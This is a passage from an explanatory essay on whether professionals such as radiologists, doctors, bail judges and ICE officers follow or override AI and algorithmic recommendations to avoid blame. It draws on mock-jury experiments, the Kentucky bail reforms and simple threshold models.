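The stakes were also low. A rehiring formula that the workers didn't know gave the best scorers a 40 per cent chance of a second job and the worst a 22 per cent chance, a difference worth at most $3.60. Low stakes could have made workers careless about accuracy, but they would also have weakened any motive to impress the specialist. Almog argues that the effect would be larger in ordinary workplaces, where evaluators care about more than accuracy in a single task. That seems plausible for image concerns in general, but workplaces with more at stake may also punish mistakes more severely.

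### Are workplaces starting to expect AI use?

Software engineering is a useful comparison because AI is already routine there. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed engineers identical code. The engineers rated its author 9 per cent less competent when they believed the author had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, found no such penalty at Microsoft. They asked 447 engineers to review four pieces of code each, and randomly varied whether the author was labelled as having used AI and whether the author was labelled as junior or senior. On a standardised scale, the AI label changed ratings of the author's competence by −0.03 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06), while a senior title raised them by 0.18. Almost 98 per cent of the reviewers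 used AI to write code themselves. In the earlier experiment, only 41 per cent had adopted AI, and the penalty came from those who hadn't.

Some Microsoft reviewers may not have noticed the AI label, which was part of a short message beside the code. Butler and colleagues didn't directly check whether they had, although reviewers mentioned AI more often when the label indicated that the author had used it. Their result is still good evidence that the penalty can become small among people who use AI routinely.

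Widespread use of AI doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from judging colleagues who use it. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment in spring 2026 in which 961 American office workers rated a colleague's email. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project if a note said that AI had helped with the email. In a separate survey by the company, 94 per cent of American office workers said they used AI at work. The note also made the colleague seem lazier, but this effect almost disappeared among participants who said that their own workplace celebrated AI. People who like AI may be more likely to work in such places, though, so the workplace culture may not explain the difference.

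Some employers now pressure workers to use AI more. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to each send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many employees stopped at almost exactly 200, and 31 per cent of queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work. When the company halved the target, queries fell by 30 per cent, and about nine-tenths of that fall came from repeated or irrelevant queries. PCWPlus' *A dolgozók úgy tesznek, mintha használnák az AI-t, hogy lenyűgözzék a főnöküket* (October 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American employees in which 48 per cent admitted exaggerating how much they used AI or how well they understood it, to meet their bosses' expectations.

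The norm therefore does seem to be shifting towards using AI in some workplaces, but not towards following its advice. Participants in Almog's experiments all used the AI and differed only in how often they accepted its answer. A hospital could require every radiologist to consult an AI and still admire those who overrule it. Evidence that engineers no longer mind AI-assisted code doesn't show what they would think of a colleague who accepted every suggestion.

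### When an override can hurt someone

Mislabelling a photograph of a dog harms nobody and doesn't lead to a lawsuit. The specialist on Upwork also saw only each worker's totals, so no worker could be blamed for a particular override. A radiologist's overrides may go unnoticed for years, but if one harms a patient, the evaluator will look closely at that case.

Almog's model can be extended to include this risk. Suppose that a mistake made by overriding the AI costs the worker more than the same mistake made by following it, and call the extra cost D, again measured in correct answers. The worker should then override the AI only if their confidence exceeds

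(κ − λ + D) / (1 + D).

With the AI's accuracy at 85 per cent and the penalty for reliance at 0.36, the threshold changes as follows.

| Extra cost of being wrong alone (D) | Confidence needed to override |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2.4 | 85% |
| 5 | 92% |

At a D of 2.4, the fear of looking dependent and the fear of being wrong after overriding the AI cancel out, and the worker chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right. Above 2.4, the worker defers to the AI even when their own answer is more reliable. The exact figures depend on a penalty measured among people labelling photographs, but the same professional could plausibly override the AI too often in routine work and too rarely when a patient might sue. Concern for the patient would weaken both tendencies.

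D could also be negative. If a jury would see following a mistaken AI as a failure to exercise independent judgment, following it would be riskier for the doctor than overriding it, and fear of blame would add to the pressure to override.

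## Does following the AI protect a professional from blame?

Whether a doctor who fears blame should follow the AI or override it depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let B be the cost to the doctor of a mistake made by overriding the AI, and F the cost of a mistake made by following it. If p is the chance that the AI is wrong, overriding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B, because an override goes wrong only when the AI was right. Following has an expected cost of p × F. A doctor who cares only about avoiding blame therefore overrides when

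p > B / (B + F).

If the penalties B and F are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent and the doctor picks the likelier answer. If B is three times F, the threshold rises to 75 per cent, so a doctor who is 70 per cent sure that the AI is wrong follows it anyway. If F is three times B, the threshold falls to 25 per cent, and the doctor rejects some recommendations that are probably right.

The rule leaves out the patient's interests and any credit a doctor gets for correctly overriding the AI. B and F also depend on what the AI recommended. Mistakenly overriding the AI leads to a needless callback if it cleared the scan, but to a missed lesion if it flagged the scan. An experiment can therefore show that one kind of override is dangerous for a doctor without showing the same for the other kind.

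### Does the AI's backing make a treatment look reasonable?

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the argument that malpractice law discourages doctors from following AI advice that departs from custom. A representative sample of about 2,000 American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose.

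The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The analysis covers 1,356 people. Many others were excluded, mainly because they failed comprehension checks.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

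The table gives the average ratings. The last column shows a rough threshold calculated from them, where the loss from a decision is a perfect 7 minus its average rating.

| Who judged | AI recommended | Doctor accepted | Doctor rejected | Override if the AI's chance of being wrong exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | Standard dose | 5.77 | 3.87 | 72% |
| US adults, 2020 | Unusual dose | 5.09 | 4.55 | 56% |
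| US adults, 2023 | Standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 | 59% |
| US adults, 2023 | Unusual dose | 5.16 | 5.03 | 52% |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | Standard dose | 6.03 | 5.31 | 64% |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | Unusual dose | 6.07 | 5.79 | 57% |
| German adults, 2023 | Standard dose | 5.24 | 4.73 | 56% |
| German adults, 2023 | Unusual dose | 4.80 | 4.94 | 48% |

(The article prints one of the German physicians' averages as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

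The thresholds are only illustrative, since points on a rating scale don't measure lost money or lost jobs. But they show that the pressure to follow the AI was strongest when it recommended standard treatment. A doctor who rejected that advice departed from both the AI and ordinary practice by giving five times the usual dose.

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the effect of the AI's recommendation from the effect of the dose itself. In 2020, the unusual dose scored 5.09 when the AI had recommended it and 3.87 when it hadn't. The standard dose scored 5.77 with the AI's backing and 4.55 without. The AI's backing therefore added 1.22 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose added 0.68 points whatever the AI had recommended. Doctors who received unusual advice were no safer giving the standard dose, which scored 4.55, than following the advice, which scored 5.09.

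Tobia and colleagues checked whether these averages hid a split between people who think doctors should obey AI and people who think they should follow custom. They didn't find two clusters of ratings, and most participants said that both considerations mattered.

The same pattern appeared among Americans in 2023, but the AI's backing was worth only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the wording may explain some of the difference, since the later survey asked specifically about accepting or rejecting the AI's advice. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the pattern held up, but the smaller effect matters more to a doctor weighing the risk of overriding the AI.

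They also describe accepting and rejecting unusual advice as statistically equivalent, but their test ruled out only differences larger than half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.8 points among American adults. Accepting the advice could still offer some protection, particularly among German physicians, whose average was 0.28 points higher when the doctor had accepted it. The physicians all came from four university hospitals and may not resemble the experts whom courts appoint.

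Neither experiment included a doctor who had no AI. The results therefore show that following the AI can look better than overriding it, but not that doctors with an AI are blamed less than doctors without one.

### Missing what the AI found

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues did include a comparison without AI. In their 2025 experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, participants acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. As AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* explains, 652 people judged one case and 682 the other. Bernstein and colleagues randomly assigned them to five versions:

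- The radiologist had no AI.
- The AI missed the abnormality too.
- The AI missed it too, and jurors learned that only 1 per cent of its all-clears were wrong.
- The AI found the abnormality.
- The AI found it, and jurors learned that 50 per cent of its alarms were false.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that in the brain bleed case, just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when no AI was used, and 50 per cent did when the AI had also missed the bleed. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, puts the figure at 72.9 per cent when the AI had found the bleed. In the lung cancer case, 78.7 per cent sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

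An AI that found the bleed made the radiologist's position much worse, while one that missed it gave little or no protection. With about 130 people in each version, the difference between 56 and 50 per cent could easily be due to chance.

Telling jurors about the AI's error rates helped radiologists in both situations. When the AI had missed the bleed, learning that only 1 per cent of its all-clears were wrong reduced support for the patient from one-half to one-third. When it had found the bleed, fewer jurors sided with the patient if they knew that half its alarms were false. Bernstein thinks people assume AI is nearly infallible and sympathise more with radiologists once they learn otherwise.

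That explanation works well for the false alarms but less well for the all-clears, because a 1 per cent error rate makes the AI look very reliable. Jurors may instead have concluded that a bleed missed by such a good system must have been hard to see, or that the radiologist had good reason to believe the scan was clear. Scharfstein and Stein's evaluators reason in a similar way when they excuse a manager who was wrong along with an able colleague. If jurors did reason this way, a more accurate AI could protect a radiologist more from blame when it is wrong, as long as jurors know how accurate it is.

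Even with a 50 per cent false-alarm rate, dismissing an alarm may be unreasonable, because half of the flagged patients do have the abnormality. Before a doctor gives a drug that could worsen a brain bleed, even a much smaller chance of a bleed would justify another careful look. Jurors may have wrongly treated the figure as a reason to ignore the AI.

### The value of a second look

Bernstein and colleagues returned to the brain bleed in a 2026 study in *Nature Health*. A patient arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke, and doctors ordered a CT scan to rule out bleeding before giving t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The drug made the bleeding worse, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

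Each of the 282 participants read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (75 per cent) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53 per cent) when the radiologist had read it twice.

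The second look removed roughly the whole penalty for contradicting the AI, since 53 per cent is close to the figure for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment. Comparing across experiments is a little risky, but the difference within this experiment is too large to dismiss as chance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 33 percentage points.

It is less clear why jurors favored the radiologist who read the scan twice. That radiologist put in more effort, but also formed an opinion before the AI could influence it. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding a radiologist who read the scan twice, both times after seeing the AI's alarm. If jurors judged that radiologist just as favorably, effort would be the better explanation. The distinction matters to hospitals because, as Bernstein acknowledges in an interview with AJMC (2026), reading every scan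 twice takes longer.

Recording an opinion first could also discourage professionals from correcting it. Workers on Upwork were reluctant to be seen abandoning their first answer for the AI's. A radiologist who has already written "no bleed" might be similarly reluctant, even when changing the report would protect the patient and avoid a lawsuit. Neither experiment combined a visible first answer with the threat of a malpractice claim.

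### Can following look like giving up responsibility?

A judge who agrees with an algorithm seems to get no protection from blame. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) described a judge deciding whether to jail a repeat drunk driver or grant probation. The judge granted probation, and the driver then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others an algorithm, a probation officer or both advised the judge, who either agreed with a recommendation of probation or disagreed with a recommendation of prison.

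The first study combined two samples of American adults, 923 people surveyed in June 2021 and 1,842 from a separate national panel. On a ten-point scale, they rated how much they blamed the judge. They blamed a judge who had advice from the algorithm more than one who decided alone, by 9 per cent of the scale when the judge agreed with the algorithm and by 6 per cent when the judge disagreed. The difference between agreeing and disagreeing was not statistically significant, and advice from a probation officer had much the same effect as advice from the algorithm.

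All these effects were small, and they made no difference to whether people would vote for the judge. A second study with 1,423 people in March 2022 found smaller changes in the same direction, which were no longer significant. If B and F are about equal, as these results suggest, a judge who wants to avoid blame should choose the answer more likely to be right.

Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. A professional can share responsibility for a disaster without bearing any less of it, because people don't divide up a fixed amount of blame. Similarly, Bettelheim reports that Johns Hopkins researchers found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

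Ozer and colleagues also asked whose judgment the decision reflected and whose it should have reflected. People who read about a judge agreeing with the algorithm were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on their own judgment, and people who said this blamed the judge more. In comments, some stressed that judges "hold the office". In the second study, the belief that the judge should have relied more on their own judgment accounted for about two-thirds of the extra blame for agreeing, but this was less than 2 per cent of the scale.

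Blame for rejecting the algorithm's advice also varied with participants' trust in experts. Those with the most trust assigned the judge about 33 per cent more blame than those with the least. A judge might therefore need to know who will assign the blame before deciding whether an override is safe. Albright suggests, in a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, that judges may expect more protection from blame than these results indicate.

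### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the conflict disappears once we separate the comparisons. A professional who already has a recommendation needs to know whether following it is safer than overriding it, while one deciding whether to use AI needs to know whether having it is safer than working alone.

| Case | Agreeing with the AI compared with disagreeing | Agreeing with the AI compared with having no AI |
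|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy dose | Less blame, mainly when the AI recommended standard treatment | Not tested |
| Missed brain bleed | Much less blame | Little or no difference |
| Judge granting probation | No clear difference | Slightly more blame, or no difference |

The experiments therefore show fairly consistently that an AI's agreement does little to reduce the blame a professional receives for a bad outcome, but their results differ on whether contradicting the AI increases that blame.

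The studies probably disagree partly because they asked different questions. Tobia and colleagues asked whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. An AI's recommendation of that decision suggests that it was at least defensible. Bernstein and colleagues asked whether the radiologist had met a duty of care, meaning the skill and care that radiologists ordinarily use. A correct alarm suggests that a careful radiologist could have found the bleed. Ozer and colleagues asked how much people blamed the judge. People can think a judge made a reasonable decision and still blame them heavily because someone died.

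The professions also differ in the kinds of questions they answer. A brain bleed is either there or not, and people may assume that a machine is good at spotting one. Whether to jail a drunk driver depends partly on mercy, punishment and how much risk the public should bear, so people could reasonably want a judge to decide even if they would be happy for a machine to read a scan. On this view, following an AI looks like good practice on technical questions but an abdication of responsibility on matters of judgment.

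This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has tested it directly, and the existing studies differ in too many ways to isolate it. A good test would ask the same people the same question about the judge and the radiologist. For now, the results suggest that doctors receive some extra blame when they contradict an AI, but they don't support the idea that all professionals are safer from blame when they agree with one.

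### False alarms are the missing half

In both radiology experiments, the radiologist missed an abnormality. The experiments show that a radiologist who wrongly dismisses an AI's alarm risks blame. They don't show what happens to a radiologist who accepts a false alarm from the AI, or who raises a false alarm after the AI has cleared the scan. Without those figures, the threshold B / (B + F) can't be calculated for either kind of disagreement, because it compares a missed abnormality with a false alarm in both cases.

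Suppose the radiologist's penalty for missing a bleed is 73 units if the AI flagged the scan, 56 if there was no AI, and 50 if the AI cleared it, in line with the mock jurors' votes. Suppose the penalty for a false alarm is 5 units whether or not the AI agreed, though this figure is only a guess. The radiologist's safest choice would then be as follows.

| AI's answer | Cost of a missed bleed | Report a bleed if its probability exceeds |
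|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 73 | 6% |
| No AI | 56 | 8% |
| Cleared | 50 | 9% |

The AI barely changes the radiologist's threshold. The risk of a lawsuit makes it safer to report a suspicion in all three cases, because missing a bleed has much worse consequences than a false alarm. This encourages the radiologist to follow the AI when it flags a scan and override it when it clears one.

In the earlier example, radiologists who wanted to look accurate signed off scans that the AI had cleared, even though they put the chance of a lesion at 43 per cent. If they were mainly worried about lawsuits over missed lesions, they would instead call those patients back. The jury experiments therefore do not support the idea that fear of being sued makes radiologists keep quiet about lesions the AI has missed.

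They do support the worry that radiologists will accept too many alarms. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird points out that patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of further tests, which everyone pays for.

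How much this matters depends on how many alarms are false. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, AI tools wrongly flagged 12.65 per cent of CT scans that showed no brain bleed, compared with 0.17 per cent for radiologists. The AI detected 95.9 per cent of real bleeds. If one scan in ten showed a bleed, the AI would raise 96 correct alarms and 114 false ones per 1,000 scans.

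That study also found that the AI had detected all 12 of the bleeds that radiologists missed, so a radiologist could realistically be sued for missing a bleed that the AI caught. But for every such case there may be a great many in which the radiologist correctly rejected an alarm, and nobody sues over those.

False alarms are even more common when the condition is rare. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* considers an AI that looks for aneurysms, weak bulges in the brain's arteries, where only 2 per cent of patients have one. At the accuracy the paper assumes, about nine in ten alarms would be false. In its experiment, false alarms made inexperienced readers of the scans significantly more likely to recommend follow-up examinations. Those readers may simply have believed the AI, so this isn't evidence of defensive deference, but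 patients might undergo more unnecessary examinations if fear of blame also pushed readers to follow the AI.

Some false alarms do serious harm. In the stroke case, wrongly reporting a bleed might cause the patient to miss t-PA and be left disabled by the clot. The patient could reasonably sue, which would raise the cost of a false alarm well above 5 units. At 50 units, the radiologist should report a bleed only if its probability exceeded 41 per cent after an alarm, or 50 per cent after an all-clear. The obvious next experiment would therefore keep the stroke patient and the AI, but make the scan clear and the alarm false. Half of the jurors would read about a radiologist who followed the AI, and the other half about one who reported a bleed on their own.

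The judge experiment has the same gap. People can see when a released driver kills someone, but they cannot see whether a jailed driver would have done so, which makes mistaken leniency easier to notice than mistaken severity. Sending a defendant to prison might therefore protect a judge from blame even if agreeing with an algorithm does not.

### What mock jurors can tell us about real cases

Mock jurors are useful because an experimenter can keep the patient, scan and injury the same and change only what the AI found. Real cases almost never differ in just one respect, most malpractice claims settle privately, and those that reach court can take years. Jurors' attitudes can matter even when there is no trial, because lawyers negotiate settlements partly by predicting what a jury would decide.

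These percentages are not probabilities of losing a case, though, because participants read a short description alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and then argue with one another. Discussion could magnify the effect of the AI, or reduce it if someone pointed out that false alarms are common. Combining votes can also turn a moderate difference between individual jurors into a large one between juries. Real juries don't work this way, but suppose that 12 jurors vote independently and the side with at least seven votes wins. If each juror has a 50 per cent chance of siding with the patient, the patient wins 39 per cent of the time. If each has a 73 per cent chance, the patient wins 92 per cent of the time.

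Real jurors may also see the scan, and hindsight can make the abnormality look obvious to them. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, argued that jurors are then hard to convince that missing it was excusable. An AI's mark on the image might make this worse by showing where the radiologist should have looked. But if the abnormality already looks obvious to the jury, the mark may add little.

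The experiments also assume that the patient has been harmed and has sued, but a doctor deciding whether to override the AI has to consider how likely each is. Preventing an injury is usually the best way to avoid a lawsuit. Tobia and colleagues note that a doctor who is very confident that the AI's advice would injure the patient may be legally safer rejecting it, even if jurors would judge a failed override more harshly.

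Court decisions provide very little guidance. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) describes a review of 803 court cases that examined 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. A patient suing a doctor would have to show that following or rejecting the software's prediction was unreasonable. Mansi and Riedl's *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems* (2025) identifies 12 American lawsuits and 19 other reports of harm related to medical AI from 2021 to 2024. It highlights insurers that use AI to deny claims, which is a different problem from a doctor deferring to an AI diagnosis.

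One of the few relevant court decisions gives doctors little reason to feel protected. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, the licence for a program used to prevent heart disease left the clinic responsible for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. The court therefore found that the developer owed no duty of care on those matters, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*. The case was about the developer's liability, not whether a doctor should have followed the software, but it shows how a contract can leave responsibility with the clinic.

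There still appears to be no reported verdict that depended on whether a doctor followed or overrode an AI. Bettelheim reported in November 2026 that experts knew of few established precedents. The question might have affected private settlements, but outsiders can't examine them.

Doctors' enquiries suggest that they are concerned about AI, but not that they face a wave of lawsuits. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* examined calls to the Canadian Medical Protective Association, which provides legal support to about 95 per cent of Canada's practising physicians. The association's advisers recorded 46 cases about AI between March 2023 and February 2025, which were requests for advice rather than malpractice claims.

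In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, interviewees worried about the legal consequences both of relying on AI and of departing from it. One psychiatrist thought that a doctor who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. The American Medical Association seems to share the concern that following AI may not protect physicians. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the association called for laws protecting physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient.

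## Do judges follow algorithms because it is safer for them?

Participants in Ozer and colleagues' survey did not blame a judge any less for agreeing with an algorithm. But judges act on the blame they expect, and they may expect that following a recommendation will give them reputational cover, meaning less blame for a bad outcome. The best evidence on this comes from *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a study of about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky from March 2011 to June 2013.

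### Advice without a new prediction

A bail decision sets the terms on which a defendant can go home before trial. If the judge sets money bail, defendants who can't pay it stay in jail. In Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail to describe the case, and the judge decides in a few minutes.

The officer also calculates a risk score from 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant has another case pending or has previously missed a court date. Judges hear only whether the risk of rearrest or failure to appear is low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). The tool is far simpler than an AI that reads scans, but it raises the same question about blame.

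In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Officers calculated risk scores the same way as before. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

Predictions and recommendations usually arrive together, so researchers can't tell which of them people are responding to. In Kentucky, judges had the predictions before the recommendation was introduced. The recommendation also differed greatly from what judges had been doing. About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been waiving money bail in only 32 per cent. To match their existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4, instead of below 14.

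### Two theories with opposite predictions

Albright's model assumes that judges want to avoid criticism. If a judge sets no money bail and the defendant is rearrested, the decision looks like a mistake. If the judge sets money bail and the defendant pays, goes home and is rearrested, the judge looks prudent. Jailing someone also has some cost for the judge, because nobody can confirm that it was necessary. The judge therefore sets money bail when

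p > dJ / M,

where p is the chance that the defendant would be rearrested or miss court, d is the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, J is the cost to the judge of jailing someone, and M is the blame for a lenient decision that goes wrong. If d is one-half, J is 1 and M is 5, the judge sets money bail whenever the risk exceeds 10 per cent.

If recommendations matter only for the information they carry, a recommendation of "no money bail" should change nothing, because the judge already knew that the defendant was at low or moderate risk. But recommendations may also protect judges from blame. If judges expect half as much blame for a lenient mistake when the state recommended leniency, M falls to 2.5 and the threshold rises to 20 per cent. Judges should then become more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants, but not towards high-risk ones.

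### What happened in Kentucky

Albright first compared how bail decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants and for high-risk defendants. Anything that affected all bail decisions in the summer of 2011, such as overcrowded jails, should have affected the high-risk group too, so their cases show roughly what would have happened without a recommendation. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who received lenient bail (no money bail) rose by 15 to 17 percentage points relative to the high-risk group. It had been 31 per cent before the law, so this was an increase of about 50 per cent. Under the same law, police were to stop arresting people for many minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences to ensure that a change in who was arrested couldn't explain the result.

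The second comparison includes only defendants near the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is hardly less risky than someone with 14, but only the first received a recommendation of leniency. The judge also heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. These differences also existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the gap in lenient bail before the law from the gap after it. The table also shows the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides.

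| Gap in lenient bail between the two sides of the boundary | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate risk (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Of defendants who scored 14 points, 16 per cent received lenient bail, so an extra 6.2 percentage points is an increase of almost 40 per cent. The recommendation may not account for all of that increase, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may have been hearing it for the first time.

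In the second row of the table, the gap between low and moderate risk was 80 per cent as large before the law as after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. If so, the label "high" could have accounted for a gap of at most 6.5 / 0.8 = 8.1 points at the upper boundary. Extending the label to the remaining fifth of cases would add at most 1.6 points, which leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation. Albright's main finding, an increase of 30 to 40 per cent for marginal cases, comes from this range.

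The range is less precise than it looks. Albright had less than three months of pre-law data, and the 2.0-point change behind the 80 per cent estimate was not statistically significant. If judges had been using the levels in only half of cases, the newly compulsory labels could, by the same calculation, explain all 6.2 points.

A simpler check is more persuasive. About 7 per cent of cases involved a misdemeanour and a defendant with a score of zero, meaning no convictions, no pending cases and no missed court dates. Any judge could see that these defendants were low risk without hearing the label, yet the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. The recommendation therefore seems to have changed decisions without giving judges new information about the defendant.

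### Is it really cover?

McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, quotes Albright's explanation that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Albright's evidence that judges think this way is anecdotal. For example, judges in New York said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. But a mandatory law shields judges from blame much better than an advisory one.

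Ruling out the first theory also doesn't establish the second, because Kentucky's judges could have become more lenient for several other reasons. For example, they knew that a defendant was at moderate risk, but not what percentage of moderate-risk defendants got into trouble, and they could have inferred from the recommendation that the percentage was low. This is less plausible for first-time defendants accused of misdemeanours, whom judges presumably already thought fairly safe.

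Judges may also have accepted that the legislature had the right to decide how much risk the public should bear. They still set money bail for roughly half of the defendants the recommendation covered, so they didn't treat it as an order. But some judges could have changed their practice out of respect for the law while others ignored it.

Judges may also follow algorithms to save effort. A judge working through a list of calls might avoid overriding a recommendation if it means giving a reason, even one as short as "flight risk." Small burdens can change what officials do. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) cites a study by Mummolo in which New York police made fewer street stops once they had to document them more fully.

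In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) suggest that people treat a recommendation as a default. In their model, a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if it went against the recommendation. They give two reasons. The first is reputational, because overriding the recommendation may lead to an audit or a public backlash. The second is that people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and may count a bad result as a loss if following the recommendation would have avoided it. This second motive would apply even if nobody else learned what the algorithm had recommended.

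Bail rates can't show whether judges follow a recommendation because it gives them cover or because it acts as a default. In the earlier example, cover halved M, which raised the judge's threshold from 10 to 20 per cent. If the recommendation instead acted as a default, and jailing someone against it felt twice as bad as before, J would double and the threshold would also rise to 20 per cent.

The effect was larger for the safest defendants, which is slightly hard for the cover theory to explain. Lenient bail rose by 14.8 percentage points for defendants with a score of zero and by 10.1 points for those with a score of 13. Cover should matter least for the safest defendants, because a judge who expects a defendant to behave has little blame to fear. Cover could still explain the difference if more judges were close to changing their minds about the safest defendants, but respect for the law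 or reluctance to give a reason would explain it at least as easily.

Albright's wording has become more cautious. In a 2024 version of the paper, Albright described the results as consistent with recommendations giving judges reputational cover for visible mistakes, such as releasing someone who is then rearrested for a violent offense. In the most recent abstract, Albright refers only to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which would also fit explanations based on defaults or effort.

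### Judges before an election

Elections come close to isolating the effect of reputation, because public scrutiny rises while the law, the algorithm and the effort of overriding it stay the same. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards.

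McLaughlin and Spiess's model describes well how judges might follow an algorithm to protect themselves. Suppose a judge thinks that releasing someone who commits a crime is three times as bad as needlessly detaining someone. The judge should release defendants whose risk is no more than 1 / (1 + 3), or 25 per cent. If a mistaken release against the algorithm's advice could also make the judge lose an election, and the judge counts this as four more units of harm, the limit for defendants the algorithm advises detaining falls to 1 / (1 + 3 + 4), or 12.5 per cent, until the election is over and it returns to 25 per cent.

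The timing is good evidence that judges were thinking about voters, but they may have cared more about looking tough on crime than about being able to use the algorithm to defend their decisions. Detaining a high-risk defendant serves both aims. If judges mainly wanted a defense, they should also have followed recommendations to release defendants more closely as the election approached. If they mainly wanted to look tough, they should have followed those recommendations less. The extra compliance had little effect on pretrial misconduct, so scrutiny didn't lead judges to use the algorithm more effectively.

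### When the recommendation to release disappears

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made roughly the opposite change to Kentucky's. Its officers used a tool that could recommend detaining an immigrant, releasing them or referring the case to a supervisor. In June 2017, ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release. Hausman found that actual releases fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent.

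This would make sense if officers had relied on the recommendation to protect them from blame and then lost that protection. But the protection can't have reassured them much, because they had overridden well over half of the tool's recommendations to release and almost none of its recommendations to detain. In one criminal court that Hausman cites for comparison, judges overrode more than half of detention recommendations.

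Obedience is a simpler explanation at ICE than in Kentucky, because ICE officers answer to supervisors, who could overrule a release and did so more often after the change. An officer could reasonably have concluded that management wanted more people detained. ICE also changed how the tool scored the risk that someone would abscond, and Hausman can't separate the effects of the new scores and the missing recommendation. The episode shows that an agency can change its policy by changing its software, but it is weaker evidence than the Kentucky case about why people comply.

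### Umpires who can't copy the machine

Researchers can use tennis to study umpires' fear of being contradicted by a machine when they have no machine advice to follow. From 2006, players at many professional tournaments could challenge a call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system, show on a stadium screen where the ball had landed. The officials called the ball in or out before they saw the machine's answer, so they couldn't copy it or treat it as a default.

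Reversing a wrong "out" call is more awkward than reversing a failure to call a ball out. If officials let a rally continue and Hawk-Eye shows that the ball was out, the challenger normally wins the point. If they wrongly call the ball out, the rally stops and the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which the players may well dispute too.

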